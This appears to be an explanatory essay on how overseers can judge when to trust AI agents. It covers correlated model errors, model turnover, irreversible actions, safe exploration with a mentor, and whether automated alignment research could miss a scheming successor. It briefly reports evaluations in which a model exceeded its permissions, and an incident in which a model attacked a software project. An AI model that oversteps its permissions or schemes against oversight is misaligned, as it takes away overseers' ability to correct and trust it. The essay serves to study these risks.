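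Using one model for every project adds shared blind spots, and the resulting correlation between results limits how much averaging them helps. If every pair of *n* results has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *n* is. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average over any number of projects would therefore be no more precise than the average over 100 independent ones.

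Researchers have found much higher correlations when models answer the same question repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two answers from one model to a rough estimation question had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so by the formula even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models together provided about 1.6 independent evaluations. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were worth 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were worth only 1.123.

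These figures are evidence against asking many copies of a model to predict an outcome instead of waiting for it, though they don't measure how strongly the outcomes of different projects are correlated. If an overseer asks 30 copies whether a half-finished warehouse is on track, 30 favourable reviews may provide little more evidence than one.

A better way to save time is to make each trial more informative. Kaur considers a test that draws out harmful behaviour from a risky system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the test draws out no harm, that result divides the odds that the system is risky by nine, and two independent results like it divide them by 81. Suppose the overseer instead used ordinary prompts, which draw out harm once in a thousand tries from a risky system and half as often from an acceptable one. About 4,400 of these prompts, all producing no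 harm, would be needed to divide the odds by nine.

In the warehouse case, the overseer could send the agent a forged invoice in week three instead of waiting years for a real fraud. But Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To use the method, the overseer must know roughly how often a risky agent would pay the invoice, and the agent must not recognise the test.

### Models that retire before the results arrive

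A model that starts a five-year project is unlikely to finish it, because newer models will probably replace it first. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by November Hong (2026) had tested a successor on the everyday work of the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

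One model's record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. An overseer who assumed that the new model would behave like the old one would have greatly overestimated this risk, and could greatly underestimate it by making the same assumption after another release.

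The claim "this model will never leak a password while in service" is decidable because the model will eventually be retired, just as the contract retires the refund agent after run 1,000. But the overseer can confirm the claim only when the model is about to be retired.

The overseer could instead judge whether the developer's process produces safe models, since the process outlasts any one model. But this gives the overseer even fewer trials, because each release counts as only one. At one release every two months, 300 releases would take 50 years, and the developer would change the process many times in those years.

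Claims about individual steps are more useful. For example, an overseer can find out within days whether the developer ran the agreed tests on a model version and whether an outside auditor saw the results before release. This shows whether the developer kept a commitment, though not whether the model is safe, and the overseer can repeat the check for every release.

Such checks depend on what the developer lets others see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, but outside readers still have to rely on its judgment for much of the case.

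### When one incident is too many

An overseer who trusts the agent until the first incident will change their mind at most once, but that doesn't help if the agent destroys the only copy of the customer records in that incident.

When a single mistake cannot be undone, a falling failure rate may not be enough to prevent disaster. Suppose the risk of disaster at run *t* is 1/*t*, starting at run 2. The risk approaches zero, and so does its average over all runs. But the chance of reaching the end of run *n* without a disaster is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*n* − 1)/*n* = 1/*n*, so disaster is certain in the long run. If the risk falls faster, as 1/*t*², the chance of never having a disaster is one half. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average risk per run.

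Irreversible projects also widen the disagreement between Bayesian overseers. Suppose a project has 10,000 steps, any of which could ruin it permanently, and A, B and C have seen 1,000 clean steps. They nearly agree about the next step, but A gives the whole project a 99.9% chance of going well, B gives it 92% and C gives it 9%. Weak merging doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the project is ten times as long as the record. The decision depends mainly on the prior probability each overseer gave to the agent never failing.

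### Why learning everything can be fatal

So far the overseer has mostly watched a log that grows without their intervention. But to learn how the agent handles $10,000 refunds, the overseer must let it handle some. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how dangerous learning this way can be.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) studies agents that choose actions and receive rewards without knowing how their environment works. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, its expected rewards approach, with probability one, the best it could still achieve from its current position. This is the equivalent, for agents that act, of a method being reliable in the limit. The paper proves that a strongly asymptotically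 optimal agent exists, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

Cohen and colleagues prove that any such agent will, with probability one, be destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem relies on their No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever.

To see why, suppose the agent has endless opportunities to press a red button but presses it only five times. Now imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the sixth press and gives perfect rewards forever after. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never presses the button a sixth time in the second one either. It therefore misses the perfect rewards and never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

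The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often, and the same reasoning applies to every plan that a program could carry out. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving *n* presses is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero. The agent can survive only if it eventually stops encountering recognisable situations in which some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't even destroy itself has lost most of its abilities.

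The standard of optimality is lenient. An agent meets it by doing as well as it can from its current position, so an agent in a hopeless trap counts as optimal. But the agent must still take fatal risks to meet this standard.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent choosing between an option that always gives a reward of one half and a second option that gives nothing until some unknown date and a reward of one from then on, or never gives any reward. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to "never", and trying the second option once at the start is worthwhile. After an unsuccessful try at step 100, it assigns "never" a probability of 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent may miss the better option forever, but the same reasoning would keep it away from a red button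 that it thinks is unlikely to help.

The theorem matters to an overseer who decides what an AI agent may do, but it doesn't apply to one who only reads a log, since that overseer has nothing to try. An overseer who rules nothing out in advance and insists on eventually finding the best policy will have to permit every kind of action repeatedly, including irreversible ones. To leave some actions untried, the overseer needs assumptions about which ones are dangerous that don't come from trial and error.

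### Asking someone who knows

An agent can learn to act safely from a person who already knows how. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the chance that an agent never causes a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a machine could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can come ever closer to the mentor's level of safety while asking ever more rarely.

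*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* explains the basic idea that an agent should act alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and ask for help in all others. The refund agent might approve a $40 refund similar to those that staff approved last week, but refer its first claim for a $10,000 machine to a manager.

This works only if the mentor knows what is safe and the agent can tell which situations are really alike. A manager who has handled thousands of refunds is a good mentor for refunds, but there may be no good mentor for a kind of five-year project that nobody has finished.

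### Can alignment research correct its own mistakes?

Alignment research may be a project of this kind. Some AI developers hope AI agents will do more and more of the research needed to make the agents' successors safe. Each generation would help show that the next isn't *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

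The argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely deploy a very capable system where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply, which people often do badly. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

Scientists also make bad judgments, but they can usually correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, but the mistake did no serious harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers lack such safe feedback, because developers might discover only after deploying a dangerous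 system that an assessment was too optimistic.

Correlated errors can also make an assessment too confident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same assumption about how AI agents work. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability of scheming is 50%, and that each paper is sure to clear an honest agent and has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming one. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers clear the agent whether or not it is scheming. The same ten results then reduce the probability of scheming only to about 9%, and further papers based on the same assumption will hardly reduce it.

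The risk also accumulates over generations. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations is 18%. At the current pace of releases, ten generations might take only a few years.

We can restate the argument in terms of how many mind changes an overseer can tolerate, though this is our reading, not one Bowkis and colleagues offer. Physicists could change their minds about light as often as necessary. But if a system could cause an irreversible disaster, even one change from "safe" to "unsafe" after deployment could come too late. Since no amount of good behaviour rules out that change, the overseer would have to rely on a claim that can be proved before deployment, such as that the system has no access to the equipment it would need to cause the disaster.

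This reading only roughly fits the point about feedback, because changing a verdict does not itself cause the damage. An overseer who withdraws a verdict of "safe" before deployment loses little, and an overseer who never notices a disaster never changes the verdict at all. A more accurate reading would limit the number of irreversible actions that rest on a false verdict. The reading also leaves out correlated errors, which affect how likely the first verdict is to be wrong, not how often the overseer will have to revise it.

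The premise that alignment researchers lack safe feedback is only partly true of today's systems, because people have been able to study some failures and revise their views. Researchers replayed an episode in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and OpenAI based its test of whether models exceed their authority on an earlier incident. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on systems weaker than people, but doubt that the results will carry over to much stronger ones.

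The argument therefore depends on whether stronger systems will first fail in ways that people can recover from. If they do, overseers can make several mistakes and still recover. Past incidents are weak evidence on this point, because people can only study failures that left survivors.

### Matching trust to what the overseer can reverse

An overseer can compare how long each decision stays reversible with how long it takes to discover a mistake. If the overseer would discover the mistake while the decision is still reversible, they can trust the agent until something goes wrong and then correct it. The table gives hypothetical figures for the shop.

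| Decision | Time available to reverse it | Time for a mistake to show | What the overseer should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a $40 refund | 60 days | 30 days | A log that someone reads every month |
| Delete old customer records | 90 days, while backups exist | Up to a year | Backups that last more than a year |
| Sign a five-year warehouse lease | 14 days | Two years | A right to leave the lease after year three, or a person's decision |
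| Send customers' addresses to a stranger | None | Minutes | A separate program that blocks the message |

Learning theorists would have the overseer start with refutable claims about reversible actions and check the log often, since a quick refutation limits the damage. On this view, the overseer can trust the refund agent from the first day. For irreversible actions, the overseer should require a claim that can be proved in advance, such as the claim that the code never pays more than $100. Their theory doesn't determine how much the shop should spend on such a proof.

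Bayesians can weigh the possible loss against the possible gain. Suppose the loss from ruining the 10,000-step project would be 20 times the gain from success. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if success is more than about 95% likely, so A would approve the project, while B and C would refuse. When a loss would be final, the overseer should check whether the decision changes under other priors that informed people would defend. If it does, the clean log is not enough evidence to settle the decision.

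Dividing the project into stages can bring the overseers closer to agreement if each stage is reversible. After 1,000 clean steps, even C gives a ten-step stage a 99% chance of finishing without an incident. The overseer can approve one stage at a time and stop at the first incident. If incidents are irreversible, dividing the project doesn't lower C's estimate of the total risk. It helps only if the overseer learns something between stages that would prevent an incident.

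An overseer who accepts only guarantees with a deadline will rarely have time to test an agent on 300 year-long projects. The agent could do 300 independent one-day jobs instead, but success on those would justify trusting it only with more one-day jobs of the same kind, not with a year-long project. The overseer should keep longer work reversible or leave it to people until enough independent results are available.

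Refusing can be irreversible too. While the overseer waits for evidence, the warehouse site may go to a competitor, or a patient may die without a drug that an AI system proposed. An overseer should therefore compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake instead of assuming that refusal is harmless. The shop can often avoid this choice by paying for more time to reverse the decision or for an earlier check. For example, keeping a backup for 13 months instead of three is much cheaper than running 300 years of trials.

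If neither is possible, the shop can require a person's approval. This can help even if the person has no better evidence than the agent about whether a five-year lease will pay off. If every branch of a large chain uses the same model, one blind spot could lead all of them to sign bad leases in the same week. Managers who decide separately are less likely to all make the same mistake together.
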